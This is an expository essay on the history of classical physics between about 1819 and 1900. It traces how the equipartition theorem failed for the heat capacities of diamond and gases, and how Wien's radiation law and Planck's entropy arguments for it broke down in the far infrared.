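# How classical physics failed outside the conditions in which it had been tested

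## Classical physics and the conditions in which it had been tested

Classical physics is the body of theory that physicists built between the late seventeenth century and the end of the nineteenth. It consists mainly of Newton's mechanics and law of gravitation, Maxwell's electromagnetism, thermodynamics, and the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules. In *A Sense of Crisis*, the historian Kragh (2012) dates the term "classical" in physics to 1899, when it referred only to mechanics. He finds that physicists began to contrast "classical" with "modern" physics in today's sense only about ten years later. Between about 1870 and 1912, experimenters made measurements in conditions nobody had reached before, and in some of those conditions the classical laws gave badly wrong answers.

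A regime is a range of conditions (of speed, temperature, wavelength or size) in which physicists use or test a law. Extrapolation means using a law outside the regime in which physicists have tested it. An engineer in 1890 who used Newton's laws to calculate the load on a bridge was working well within the tested regime. A physicist that year who applied the same equations to a particle moving at half the speed of light would have been extrapolating.

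### Four theories and their successes

In Newton's mechanics, a body's acceleration is proportional to the force on it and inversely proportional to its mass, which stays the same at every speed. Under his law of gravitation, any two bodies attract each other with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The most famous success of these laws was the prediction of Neptune. Uranus kept straying from its calculated path, but astronomers did not doubt the law of gravitation, which had been confirmed repeatedly, as *The History of Astrometry* (2012) notes. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it had to be. In 1846 Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune within one degree of that position, according to *Genesis of general relativity* (2016).

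James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetism brought the separate laws of Coulomb, Ampère and Faraday into what *The conception of photons* (2017) calls a common conceptual framework. In Maxwell's equations a changing electric field produces a magnetic field and vice versa, so a disturbance in either travels outwards as a wave. The wave's speed, calculated from electrical and magnetic measurements alone, equals the speed of light, and Maxwell concluded that light is such a wave. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz made waves of the same kind with electric sparks, detected them across a room, and showed that they reflect and refract as light does.

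Thermodynamics deals with heat and work without assuming anything about what matter consists of. Its first law is the conservation of energy. Its second law is that heat does not pass by itself from a colder body to a hotter one or, more generally, that the entropy of an isolated system (a measure of its molecular disorder) does not decrease. One of its best results concerns the black body, an ideal body that absorbs all the radiation falling on it and whose own emission depends only on its temperature. A small hole in the wall of a closed oven is nearly a black body. Josef Stefan found by experiment in 1879 that the total radiation of a hot body grows as the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so doubling the temperature multiplies the radiation by sixteen. Montambaux (2026), in *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*, recounts how Ludwig Boltzmann derived this rule in 1884 from the second law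 and a result of Maxwell's about the pressure of radiation. Radiation with energy u per unit volume exerts a pressure p = u/3 on the walls of its container. For anything whose energy per unit volume depends on temperature alone, the second law requires u = T(dp/dT) − p. Substituting u/3 for p gives 4u = T(du/dT), so u must be proportional to T⁴.

Kinetic theory, unlike thermodynamics, describes a gas as molecules that fly about and collide. Their impacts on the walls produce its pressure, and its temperature measures their average energy of motion. Maxwell, in the chapter *On the Molecular Theory of the Constitution of Bodies* of his textbook *Theory of Heat*, took diffusion, the spreading of one gas or liquid through another, as the strongest evidence for this motion. A sharper test used heat capacity, the heat needed to warm a given amount of substance by one degree. A gas has a larger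 heat capacity when it is free to expand than when its volume is fixed, because in expanding it also does work. For a gas of single atoms, the theory predicts that the ratio of the larger heat capacity to the smaller is 5/3, or 1.67, provided that heat goes only into the atoms' motion and not into anything inside them. Chemists believed that mercury vapour consisted of single atoms, and August Kundt found very nearly this ratio for it. Kelvin (1901), in *Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light*, called the agreement a beautiful illustration of the theory and added the newly discovered gases argon, helium and krypton, with measured ratios between 1.61 and 1.67.

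### The range behind the successes

The planets that confirmed Newton's mechanics so well move far more slowly than light. The Earth orbits the Sun at 30 kilometres per second, about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. Mercury, the fastest planet, reaches less than twice the Earth's speed, and air molecules at room temperature move at about a sixtieth of it. Relativity's corrections to Newton's mechanics depend on the square of the ratio of a body's speed to that of light. At the Earth's speed this square is one part in a hundred million, far too small to notice in almost any measurement of the time.

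Astronomers did reach that accuracy in one case. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and in 1859 Le Verrier calculated that it turns 38 seconds of arc per century more than the pull of the other planets explains (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1882 Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 42.95. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the discrepancy is about eight parts in a hundred million of the angle it covers. It was too large to be observational error, because by 1900, according to *Testing Theories of Gravity with Planetary Ephemerides* (2023), catalogues gave the planets' positions to within a few seconds of arc.

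Le Verrier attributed the discrepancy to a second unseen planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun than Mercury. In 1846 he had written, in a passage quoted in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), that the law of gravitation should be changed only as a last resort, once every other explanation had failed. This was a sensible policy after the discovery of Neptune. But nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915. Mercury's orbit was thus a sign that Newton's law had a limit, but astronomers could not tell from the observations alone whether the law was wrong or their list of planets was incomplete. Some did blame the law, and Kragh describes several unsuccessful attempts around 1900 to improve it or derive it from electrodynamics.

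The other theories had been tested in a similarly narrow range of conditions. Kelvin's figures for air came from measurements "at ordinary temperatures and pressures", and most work on solids was done near room temperature or above it. Optical experiments used visible and near-visible light, with wavelengths a little under one thousandth of a millimetre. Hertz's waves were about a million times longer, and much of the range between was almost unexplored.

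The laws of classical physics, as known in 1890, did not include the conditions in which they had been tested or the point at which they would fail. By Newton's second law, a constant force that acts for long enough will bring a body to any speed. *Blackbody Radiation in Classical Physics* (2017) points out that classical mechanics "has no fundamental velocity", whereas Maxwell's equations contain the speed of light. Mechanics therefore has no standard by which a speed is large or small. Maxwell's equations for empty space contain no special wavelength, and the laws of thermodynamics single out no temperature except absolute zero.

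Physicists sometimes applied the laws far outside the conditions in which they had been tested. In 1867 Rudolf Clausius applied the second law of thermodynamics, which had come from the study of steam engines, to the entire universe. He concluded that the universe was moving towards a final state that would be uniform and unchanging. Critics replied that the law might not hold for an infinitely large universe. According to Kragh, most professional scientists stayed out of the dispute because they thought it was metaphysical.

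Maxwell himself set a limit to the second law of thermodynamics. In *Theory of Heat* he wrote that it is true as long as we deal with bodies "only in mass", that is, with immense numbers of molecules together. He imagined a being who could see single molecules and who opened and closed a small hole in a partition so that only fast ones passed one way and only slow ones the other. One side of the vessel would grow hotter and the other colder, with no work done. Maxwell found this limit of number and size by reasoning about the molecular basis of the law, but nobody had a comparable limit for speed or wavelength.

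Some physicists believed that their work was essentially complete, but Kragh judges that this was hardly the general view. Kelvin is often said to have announced in 1900 that only a few more decimal places remained to be measured. Montambaux finds that people who repeat the quotation never give a source for it, and that the lecture they usually have in mind presents two serious unsolved problems. The American physicist Albert Michelson, who has also been quoted selectively, expected in 1903 that most laws would show apparent exceptions "whenever the circumstances of experiment are such that extreme cases can be examined". He thought these exceptions would almost surely lead to further laws that worked alongside the old ones without replacing them. One of his examples was the discovery of Neptune, and his expectation was reasonable given the record up to then.

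### The equipartition theorem

Two of the three great failures involve a single theorem about how heat is divided among the motions inside a body, and stating it requires a way to count those motions. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a molecule or other system can hold energy, such as motion along one axis; a single atom in a gas has three. For things that vibrate, the unit to count is the mode, one standing-wave pattern in which a string, a solid or the radiation in a cavity can vibrate. A guitar string can vibrate as a whole, in halves, in thirds and so on, and any small motion of the string is a mixture of these patterns. Maxwell explained in his textbook that the small vibrations of any connected system break up in this way into simple ones, each following the law of a pendulum. A solid of N atoms therefore amounts to 3N separate oscillators.

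According to the equipartition theorem, each quadratic term in the energy of a system in thermal equilibrium averages kT/2, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A quadratic term contains the square of a speed or a displacement, such as the kinetic energy ½mv² or the energy ½αx² of a spring of stiffness α stretched by a distance x.

The proof starts from the Boltzmann distribution, the rule that in thermal equilibrium the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). States of high energy are therefore rare, and they become less rare as the temperature rises. Suppose that the energy consists of a term ax² plus other terms that do not involve x. The exponential then splits into a factor for x and a factor for everything else, and the second factor cancels when one takes the average. As Steane (2025), in *Derivation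 of the equipartition theorem*, shows, what remains is

average of ax² = ∫ ax² e^(−ax²/kT) dx ÷ ∫ e^(−ax²/kT) dx,

with both integrals running over all values of x. Now measure x in units of √(kT/a), by writing x = y√(kT/a). In the exponent ax²/kT becomes y², the factor ax² in front becomes kTy², and the change from dx to dy brings in the same constant above and below the line, where it cancels. The average is then kT multiplied by ∫ y² e^(−y²) dy ÷ ∫ e^(−y²) dy. That last ratio is a pure number, one half. The constant a has disappeared.

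A spring's stiffness does not affect the average energy it stores when its surroundings jostle it. A stiffer spring takes more energy to stretch a given distance, but the jostling stretches it less, and the two effects balance exactly. For a spring with energy ½αx², *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* (2010) gives the average of x² as kT/α. A spring that is a hundred times stiffer therefore has a typical displacement a tenth as large, but stores the same average energy. For a given mass, a stiffer spring also vibrates faster. An oscillator's energy has two quadratic terms, one for its motion and one for its displacement, so it averages kT whether the oscillator vibrates once a second or a million million times a second.

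The heat capacity of a substance can then be calculated by counting the terms in its energy. An atom of a gas has three terms and an average energy of 3kT/2. A solid of N atoms has an average energy of 3NkT, so its heat capacity is 3R per mole of atoms, or about 25 joules per kelvin (R, the gas constant, is k times the number of atoms in a mole). This is close to what Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit had found for many solid elements in 1819, long before the theorem that explained it.

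Physicists first proposed equal sharing of energy only for the flight of colliding spheres of different masses. Kelvin, who never accepted the general proof, traced how the claim grew. Boltzmann extended it in 1868 to any finite number of particles acting on each other by any law of force, and Maxwell extended it in 1878 to any mechanical system. Maxwell needed one assumption, that a system left to itself will sooner or later pass through every state that its total energy allows. Lord Rayleigh defended the reasoning in *The Law of Partition of Kinetic Energy* in January 1900. He admitted that the assumption is very restrictive if taken literally, but he thought that most of the known exceptions were rather special cases, and he held that the result covers liquids and solids as well as gases.

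Rayleigh also saw that equipartition has a strange consequence, which is that a very stiff rod can't be treated as rigid and its stretching left out of the calculation, as is usual in mechanics. However strong the bond between two atoms in a molecule, he wrote, "practical rigidity is never secured", and the vibration along the bond must take the same share of energy as it would if the bond were extremely weak.

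Modern statements of the equipartition theorem carry a condition that Maxwell's did not. In Steane's version, a term contributes kT/2 "when the associated motion is highly excited". The condition is needed because the proof replaces a sum over separate states with an integral, which is a good approximation only if the temperature is high enough for many states to contribute. In the nineteenth century nobody had a reason to think that the states were separate. In classical physics energy could vary by arbitrarily small amounts, so the theorem applied equally to soft and stiff vibrations at every temperature.

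The classical laws failed in three ranges of conditions. In heat radiation, the accepted formula for the spectrum failed when measurements reached far into the infrared. Equipartition worked there but gave an infinite energy when physicists applied it to the shortest wavelengths. At low temperatures, solids absorbed far less heat per degree than equipartition requires. At speeds close to that of light, a given force accelerated electrons less and less, as though their mass grew with their speed.

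## Heat capacities that broke the equipartition rule, 1819 to 1900

The equipartition theorem first failed when it could not predict some heat capacities. It worked well for most solid elements and for gases made of single atoms, but it gave wrong values for diamond and air. Physicists knew of both discrepancies by the 1870s, more than twenty years before anyone applied the theorem to radiation.

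### Dulong and Petit's rule for solids

On 19 April 1819 Pierre-Louis Dulong reported to the Académie des Sciences in Paris on the heat capacities of thirteen elements, which he had studied with the physicist Alexis Petit. For each element they multiplied the heat capacity of one gram by the relative weight of the atom, and the product was nearly the same for all thirteen. In modern units it lies between 24.6 and 25.6 joules per kelvin per mole of atoms. A gram of lead needs about a quarter as much heat as a gram of iron to warm by one degree, and it contains about a quarter as many atoms.

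*The strange case of Dr. Petit and Mr. Dulong* (Piazza, 2018) describes how Dulong and Petit found these values by timing how fast samples cooled. They ground each element to powder and packed a small amount into a silver cylinder with a thermometer down the middle. They put the cylinder in low-pressure air inside a blackened vessel surrounded by melting ice, and timed its cooling from 10 to 5 degrees above its surroundings. The same silver surface lost heat at the same rate in every run, so a longer cooling time meant a larger heat capacity.

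The agreement in Dulong and Petit's table is suspiciously good. Modern values for the same elements scatter about twice as widely, and for cobalt and tellurium they combined a wrong atomic weight with a wrong specific heat, and the errors happened to cancel. In 2002 the chemist Carmen Giunta accused them of making up data. Piazza thinks they may have selected or adjusted their results, but he finds the charge of fabrication unproven. The rule does not depend on their data, because Victor Regnault measured the elements again around 1840 and found that the products of atomic weight and specific heat differed by no more than 10 per cent, although the atomic weights differed by a factor of seven. Chemists came to trust the rule enough to correct atomic weights with it. Dmitri Mendeleev used it when he raised the weight of uranium from 116 to 240 for his periodic table of 1871.

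Boltzmann explained the Dulong-Petit rule in 1871 using equipartition. The theorem gives a solid a heat capacity of 3R per mole of atoms, or 24.9 joules per kelvin, which physicists call the Dulong-Petit value. It should be the same at every temperature, apart from small corrections for vibrations too large to be exactly harmonic.

### Weber's diamonds

Regnault had already found solids that broke the rule. His average for the elements that obeyed it was about 26 joules per kelvin per mole, but he found 21 for silicon, 11 for boron and 7 for diamond. These are light elements with high melting points. Carbon was especially puzzling because experimenters disagreed about the heat capacity of even a single form of it. Regnault's figure for natural graphite was 16 per cent higher than the chemist Hermann Kopp's, and Kopp blamed the difference on the heat that porous samples give off when they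 get wet.

Heinrich Weber, then an assistant in Hermann von Helmholtz's laboratory in Berlin, reported in the *Philosophical Magazine* in October 1872 that these disagreements followed a pattern. The experimenters who had heated their samples most had found the largest heat capacities. Weber suspected that the heat capacity of carbon itself rose with temperature.

To test this, he borrowed the two largest and purest diamonds in the Berlin mineral collection, together weighing just over a gram. He heated them to a known temperature and then cooled them to 0 °C in an ice calorimeter, which measures heat by the amount of ice it melts. Diamond is not porous, so neither trapped gas nor the heat of wetting could disturb the result. Weber made 33 measurements at 12 temperatures between 0 and 200 °C. Each gave the average heat capacity between 0 °C and the higher temperature, and he calculated the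 heat capacity at individual temperatures from how this average rose. In modern units, it nearly tripled, from 4.8 joules per kelvin per mole at 0 °C to 9.6 at 100 °C and 14.0 at 200 °C. James Dewar had reported a similarly rapid rise for carbon to the British Association that August, from experiments at much higher temperatures.

Weber was at first unsure whether his result counted for or against Dulong and Petit's law. He calculated that diamond would reach the heat capacity the law requires at about 525 °C, if his formula held that far. He wrote that this could be called a confirmation, but that it might be better to see it as a strong argument against the law, which "loses all physical and chemical value" if its validity depends essentially on the temperature.

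By 1875 he had extended the measurements to about −50 °C at one end and nearly 1,000 °C at the other. Einstein, who later studied under Weber in Zurich, listed the results for diamond in *Theory of Specific Heat* (1907). Converted into modern units, some of them are:

| Temperature (°C) | Heat capacity of diamond (joules per kelvin per mole) | Share of the Dulong-Petit value |
|---|---|---|
| −51 | 3.2 | 13% |
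| 11 | 5.7 | 23% |
| 85 | 8.9 | 36% |
| 206 | 13.7 | 55% |
| 607 | 22.1 | 89% |
| 807 | 22.5 | 90% |
| 985 | 23.0 | 92% |

The heat capacity climbs steeply and then levels off just below 3R. Weber found the same general behaviour in boron and silicon, according to the EE Academic Genealogy Project's *Heinrich F. Weber*. He was now optimistic, announcing in a passage that Piazza quotes that the three exceptions "have been eliminated" and that the law had become rigorous.

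This was a reasonable position for a chemist, because the rule could still be used if the sample was hot enough. In 1885 Thomas Humpidge used Weber's finding to settle the atomic weight of beryllium, another light element with an odd heat capacity. But the finding did not rescue equipartition, which gives 3R at −51 °C as well as at 985 °C. At the lower temperature, diamond's heat capacity was about an eighth of that. Piazza calls Weber's rescue of the rule a way of getting round the real problem, which Einstein solved only in 1907, using quantum theory.

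Weber's formula of 1872 fitted the data for diamond between 0 and 200 °C, but the later measurements show that it was inaccurate at higher temperatures. At 607 °C it gives a heat capacity of 28.4 joules per kelvin per mole, while the measured value is 22.1. The formula did not predict that the heat capacity would level off. Weber himself had said that it would probably not hold strictly at such temperatures.

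Dulong and Petit had warned about such formulas in an earlier study of cooling. They wrote that one can always fit measurements by adding more terms, but that the resulting formula almost always becomes inaccurate outside the range of the data. They looked for a simple general law, and concluded that the heat a body radiates grows exponentially, by 0.77 per cent for each degree. Their law was also wrong, but Piazza finds that it fits their original data about as well as Stefan's fourth-power law of 1879. Stefan needed measurements on a platinum wire at up to 1,200 °C to show that his law was better.

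### The two heat capacities of a gas

The difficulty with gases appeared at room temperature and in the commonest gases of all. It concerns the ratio of a gas's heat capacity at constant pressure to its heat capacity at constant volume. Suppose that the energy of each molecule has f quadratic terms. By equipartition a mole of the gas then holds an energy of f × RT/2, and its heat capacity at constant volume is fR/2. At constant pressure there is also the work of expansion. Since pV = RT for a mole of gas, warming it by one degree increases pV by R, and this is the work it does. The heat capacity at constant pressure is therefore fR/2 + R. Dividing this by fR/2 gives

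ratio = 1 + 2/f.

The more ways a molecule has of holding energy, the closer the ratio comes to 1.

Experimenters could find the ratio of a gas's two heat capacities from the speed of sound. Newton's formula for that speed assumes that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave compresses it. For air at 0 °C, the formula gives about 280 metres per second. The real speed is about 331, because the compressed air has no time to lose its heat and so resists compression more. The ratio of the heat capacities is the square of 331/280, about 1.40.

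In 1860, Maxwell worked out what happens when colliding particles are not perfect spheres, so that collisions set them spinning. Such a particle has three energy terms for its motion through space and three for its rotation, which makes the ratio of the gas's heat capacities 1.33. He concluded that a system of such particles could not have the ratio measured in real gases.

A more realistic model, in which the bond between the two atoms of a nitrogen or oxygen molecule acts like a spring, makes the disagreement worse. The molecule then has three energy terms for motion through space, two for rotation and two for vibration along the bond, so f = 7 and the predicted ratio is 1.29. Montambaux describes the same discrepancy using the heat capacity at constant volume, which should be 7R/2 but is about 5R/2. The difference, R, is exactly the contribution predicted for the vibration.

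Kelvin compared prediction and measurement for several gases. The table gives some of his figures, together with the two rigid models.

| Model of the molecule | f | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single atom | 3 | 1.67 | krypton 1.67, helium 1.65 |
| Two atoms, rigidly joined | 5 | 1.40 | air 1.41, oxygen 1.41, chlorine 1.32 |
| Rigid body of any shape | 6 | 1.33 | |
| Two atoms joined by a spring | 7 | 1.29 | the same gases as for two rigid atoms |
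| Three atoms, all able to vibrate | 12 | 1.17 | carbon dioxide 1.30 |
| Four atoms, all able to vibrate | 18 | 1.11 | ammonia 1.31 |

Kelvin also used a theorem of Clausius's that gives, without assuming equipartition, the fraction of a gas's heat energy in the translational motion of its molecules. For air, the measured ratio of heat capacities makes this fraction about 61 per cent, whereas equipartition with seven energy terms predicts three sevenths, or 43 per cent.

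Maxwell told the Chemical Society in February 1875 that this was "the greatest difficulty yet encountered by the molecular theory". He thought the problem went beyond a few extra terms, because of what physicists had learned from spectra. A glowing gas gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which appear through a prism as separate bright lines. Physicists took each line to mark the frequency of a vibration inside the molecule, like one of the notes of a bell. Many gases have a great many lines, so their molecules ought to have a great many vibrations, each adding two to f. Kelvin gave the example of a molecule with 41 atoms and 117 possible vibrations, for which the ratio would be 1.008.

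The theory's success with mercury vapour was therefore also a puzzle. Kundt and Emil Warburg had obtained the ratio of 1.67 in the mid-1870s from sound waves in a glass tube. Fine dust in the tube gathered into a regular pattern that showed the wavelength, which let them compare the speed of sound in the vapour with its speed in air. The theory predicts this ratio for atoms whose only motion is flight in three directions. Yet mercury vapour has many spectral lines, which seemed to show that its atoms also vibrated. If those vibrations took their share of the heat, the ratio should have been close to 1.

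### Ways out

In 1876 Boltzmann proposed that the molecules of the common gases behave like rigid dumbbells. The two atoms, held at a fixed distance, can move together in three directions and rotate about two axes. They cannot vibrate, and if they are smooth, collisions cannot make them spin about the line joining them. This makes f equal to 5 and the ratio exactly 1.40. He treated a mercury atom as a smooth rigid ball that collisions cannot spin, so f is 3. The model accounted for the heat capacity ratios of air, oxygen, hydrogen and mercury vapour.

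But he had chosen the model to fit the measurements, and rigid molecules could not produce spectral lines. The model also failed for chlorine, whose ratio of 1.32 corresponds to an f of 6.25, because f must be a whole number. Under equipartition, even a very strong bond cannot be treated as rigid.

Boltzmann had also suggested that the way molecules act on the ether, the medium supposed to carry light, might explain the discrepancy. Maxwell pointed out in his 1875 lecture that this would increase the discrepancy, because the ether would add more ways of holding energy and the calculated heat capacity was already too large.

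In the 1890s Boltzmann offered a better defence of the rigid molecule. He suggested that molecules might vibrate, but that collisions pass energy to the vibrations so slowly that they could take days or even years to reach their full share. A gas would then behave in any ordinary experiment as if its molecules were rigid. This explained how a molecule could have spectral lines while its vibrations added nothing to the heat capacity. It was also consistent with the equipartition theorem, which applies only to systems in equilibrium. James Jeans later used the same idea to defend equipartition for radiation. But nobody had seen a gas slowly take up the missing heat. The argument was also hard to apply to solids, because the atoms in copper reach their full share of vibrational energy at once, while those in cold diamond never do.

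Kelvin preferred to doubt the theorem, and in the 1890s he looked for a simple mechanical system in which equal sharing fails. In 1892 he thought he had found one, with three bodies moving along a line. The middle body, B, is attached to a very stiff spring and collides with A on one side and C on the other. A and C have equal masses, but a force repels A near the end of its path. Kelvin argued that the collisions make A's average total energy equal to C's average kinetic energy. He concluded that A's average kinetic energy must be less than C's, since part of A's energy goes into moving against the repelling force.

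Rayleigh found the mistake in January 1900. If a repelling force is so strong that A gets past it only when A carries nearly all the energy of the system, A then moves slowly on the far side and stays there for a long time. These long, high-energy periods raise A's average total energy above C's, so their average kinetic energies can still be equal. Kelvin conceded that his case had been "quite indecisive".

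Kelvin then tried to test the theorem by having his secretary, William Anderson, draw the path of an imaginary ball bouncing inside a triangle and measure the length and direction of 600 successive flights. By equipartition, the ball's energy of motion should on average be the same in every direction, but Anderson's figures differed by about 7 per cent between the directions of greatest and least energy. In another trial, a single atom was confined in a kind of cage that other atoms could enter, and the atoms that entered had on average 2.4 times as much energy as the one confined there. Kelvin and Anderson worked through more than five thousand impacts in all, using cards from a shuffled pack to choose some of the starting conditions.

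The result for the triangle was weaker evidence than Kelvin thought. Even if the 600 directions had been completely random, one would expect a difference of 4 or 5 per cent by chance, and Kelvin admitted that another set of 600 might give a quite different figure. Some systems do not share their energy equally, but a few artificial exceptions could not explain why the theorem held for only some of the motions in real gases and solids.

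### Kelvin's lecture of April 1900

Kelvin presented these doubts to a wider audience on 27 April 1900, at the Royal Institution in London. He said that two clouds obscured the beauty and clearness of the theory that heat and light are forms of motion. One was equipartition, and the other was the question of how the Earth can move through the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for signs of this motion and found none, and Kelvin could see no flaw in their experiment. He mentioned George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's suggestion that bodies shrink slightly in the direction of their motion, but he still considered this cloud "very dense".

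The second cloud in Kelvin's lecture of April 1900 was the equipartition rule, and his evidence against it came from the heat capacities of gases. Montambaux shows that many later accounts are wrong to say that the cloud was black-body radiation, which Kelvin did not mention. Louis de Broglie had already made this mistake in his doctoral thesis of 1924. When Kelvin spoke, nobody had yet published a calculation of the black-body spectrum from equipartition; Rayleigh did so in June 1900.

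The famous remark that physics was complete except for a few decimal places seems to have been attributed to Kelvin in a similar way. Maxwell described this opinion in a lecture at Cambridge in 1871 in order to reject it. In 1894 Michelson said that an unnamed "eminent physicist" expected future discoveries in the sixth place of decimals. Robert Millikan, who was in the audience, guessed that Michelson meant Kelvin. The physicist Steven Weinberg later looked for the remark in Kelvin's collected speeches and could not find it. In the version of Kelvin's lecture that people now repeat, he calls the Michelson experiment and black-body radiation two minor problems. The actual lecture runs to forty printed pages, and in most of them he attacks a theorem that he thought was destructive to the kinetic theory of gases.

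Rayleigh took the same measurements just as seriously but drew a different conclusion. Since he accepted the proof of equipartition, he could not blame a bad model of the gas molecule. He wrote in January 1900 that the difficulty concerned "not the theory of gases merely" but general dynamics. The whole method of mechanics founded by Joseph-Louis Lagrange relies on treating very stiff bodies as rigid, which equipartition does not allow.

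Rayleigh thought physics needed an escape from the "destructive simplicity" of the theorem, so that motions involving a large potential energy would receive less than an equal share. He saw that this would mean giving up Maxwell's assumption for systems with an immense number of degrees of freedom. Kelvin quoted the passage at the end of his printed lecture and replied that the simplest escape was to deny the conclusion. Denying it would have removed the discrepancy in gases, but also Boltzmann's explanation of why most solids have a heat capacity of 3R. Rayleigh's description of what was missing fits Weber's diamonds well, since their atoms are light and strongly bound, and in the cold their vibrations take up far less than an equal share of the heat.

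## Wien's radiation law and its failure in the far infrared, 1859 to 1900

In the late 1890s physicists seemed to understand heat radiation much better than heat capacities. They had a formula for the spectrum of a black body that agreed with nearly every measurement, and in 1899 Max Planck argued that it could fail only where the second law of thermodynamics failed. The next year experimenters in Berlin found that the formula was badly wrong in the far infrared, at wavelengths about a hundred times those of visible light.

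### What follows from thermodynamics

In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff concluded that the radiation inside a closed oven with walls at a uniform temperature cannot depend on what the walls are made of. Suppose that an oven lined with soot held more red light than an equally hot oven lined with iron. If a filter between them let only red light through, energy would flow from the first oven to the second. The first would cool and the second would heat up with no work done, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. The intensity must therefore be the same function of wavelength and temperature in every oven, and a black body radiates according to this function. Kirchhoff did not know what the function was. The fourth-power law of Stefan and Boltzmann gives only its total over all wavelengths.

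In 1893 Wilhelm Wien worked out how the spectrum changes with temperature, using a thought experiment that he described in his Nobel lecture, *On the Laws of Thermal Radiation* (1911). A box with perfectly reflecting walls contains radiation from a black body, and the walls move slowly inwards. Each time a wave bounces off an approaching wall, its wavelength becomes slightly shorter, much as an approaching siren sounds higher. As the box shrinks, every wavelength decreases in proportion to the box's length L. Pushing the walls in against the pressure of the radiation takes work, which adds to the radiation's energy, so the energy density grows as 1/L⁴. Since the energy density is also proportional to T⁴, the temperature T grows as 1/L. The product of wavelength and temperature, λT, therefore stays the same for every wave.

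Wien then used the second law again. The compressed radiation must have exactly the spectrum of a black body at the new temperature, because otherwise one could use colour filters to get work out of two boxes of radiation that were equally hot. It follows that the intensity E at each wavelength has the form

E = λ⁻⁵ f(λT),

where f depends only on the product λT. This is Wien's displacement law. One consequence is that the wavelength of strongest radiation is inversely proportional to the temperature. A body at 1,000 K radiates most strongly at about 2.9 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre), and a body at 2,000 K at half that wavelength.

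The displacement law makes it possible to calculate the spectrum at any temperature from a measurement of the whole spectrum at one temperature. But the law does not determine f, and thermodynamics does not provide that first spectrum. In Wien's words, the law "exhausts the conclusions that can be drawn from pure thermodynamics".

### Wien's law of 1896

To find f, Wien had to guess how matter produces radiation. He imagined that it came from the molecules of a gas, and that each molecule emitted a single wavelength that depended only on its speed. By Maxwell's law of molecular speeds, a case of the Boltzmann distribution, the number of molecules at a given speed contains a factor e^(−a/T), where a is larger for faster molecules. If each speed corresponds to one wavelength, the intensity at that wavelength should contain a similar factor. The displacement law then leaves only one possible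 form:

E = C λ⁻⁵ e^(−c₂/λT),

where C and c₂ are constants. The modern value of c₂ is 14,388 µm·K. This formula is Wien's law, which physicists distinguish from his displacement law.

The λ⁻⁵ and the combination λT came from thermodynamics, but the exponential came from Wien's assumption about molecules, for which he had no independent evidence. Montambaux calls the argument incorrect, but the formula fit measurements very well. In 1896 Friedrich Paschen, a leading infrared experimenter, arrived at almost the same formula by fitting measurements. In *Beyond the infrared*, González de Arrieta (2022) considers Paschen's 1897 work, at wavelengths of 1 to 8 µm, the most convincing evidence for Wien's law. By 1899 Paschen and his colleague H. Wanner had extended the range of agreement to 0.5–9.2 µm.

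### Planck's argument from entropy

Planck wanted to derive the law from better-established physics. Since Kirchhoff's function is the same for every material, he could use an imaginary material. He chose simple electric oscillators, which he called resonators, each absorbing and emitting radiation of one frequency. He used Maxwell's equations to relate a resonator's average energy U to the intensity of the radiation around it. To find how U depends on temperature, he needed the resonator's entropy S as a function of U, because in thermodynamics 1/T = dS/dU.

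In May 1899 Planck defined the entropy S of a resonator by a formula. He proved that with this formula the total entropy of resonators and radiation never decreases, and he derived Wien's law from it. He tried other formulas and found none that worked. He told the Berlin Academy that Wien's law was therefore a necessary consequence of the increase of entropy, and that its limits, if it had any, would "coincide with those of the second law of thermodynamics" (translation given in Nauenberg 2016, *Max Planck and the birth of the quantum hypothesis*).

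Two very different theories, as well as experiment, now seemed to support Wien's law, but the theories were not independent. Nauenberg shows that solving Wien's law for 1/T, setting the result equal to dS/dU and integrating gives Planck's entropy formula. He concludes that Planck found the formula this way. If so, Planck derived Wien's law from an expression that already contained it.

By March 1900 Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim had reported deviations from Wien's law. Planck was not yet convinced by them, but they led him to re-examine his assumptions in *Entropie und Temperatur strahlender Wärme*. He considered a resonator whose energy differs from its equilibrium value by a small amount ΔU. When its energy changes by dU, the total entropy changes by

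−dU × ΔU × g(U),

where g(U) is proportional to −d²S/dU². A resonator with too much energy loses some, and one with too little gains some, so dU and ΔU always have opposite signs. Entropy therefore increases whenever g is positive, and the second law requires nothing more. Planck conceded that any positive function would do, including the one implied by a rival radiation formula that Max Thiesen had just published. He corrected his statement of 1899 accordingly.

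To single out Wien's law he added an argument about n identical resonators that all undergo the same change independently. Their total gain in entropy must be n times the gain of one. Planck also assumed that he could calculate this gain by treating the whole group like a single resonator and putting the group's total energy, excess and change into the same expression. This gives

(n dU) × (n ΔU) × g(nU) = n × dU × ΔU × g(U),

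which simplifies to g(nU) = g(U)/n. The only function that satisfies this for every n is a constant divided by U. Integrating it once and setting dS/dU equal to 1/T makes U proportional to e^(−constant/T), as in Wien's law.

The weak point was Planck's unproven assumption that it makes no difference how many resonators share the energy. He made it because the connection between energy and entropy would otherwise be hard to understand, yet he wrote that the new calculation had strengthened his confidence in the result. He gave up the assumption in October 1900, when he accepted in *On an Improvement of Wien's Equation for the Spectrum* that the energy of the single resonator might matter too. The second law was unaffected, because it had never required Wien's law.

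### Rayleigh's objection

In June 1900 Lord Rayleigh published a two-page note, *Remarks upon the law of complete radiation*, in which he called Wien's law, from the theoretical side, "little more than a conjecture". He acknowledged Paschen's measurements but found it hard to accept that, however hot a black body became, its intensity at a fixed wavelength could never exceed Cλ⁻⁵. The law implies this limit because c₂/λT approaches zero as the temperature rises, so the exponential approaches 1 and the intensity approaches Cλ⁻⁵.

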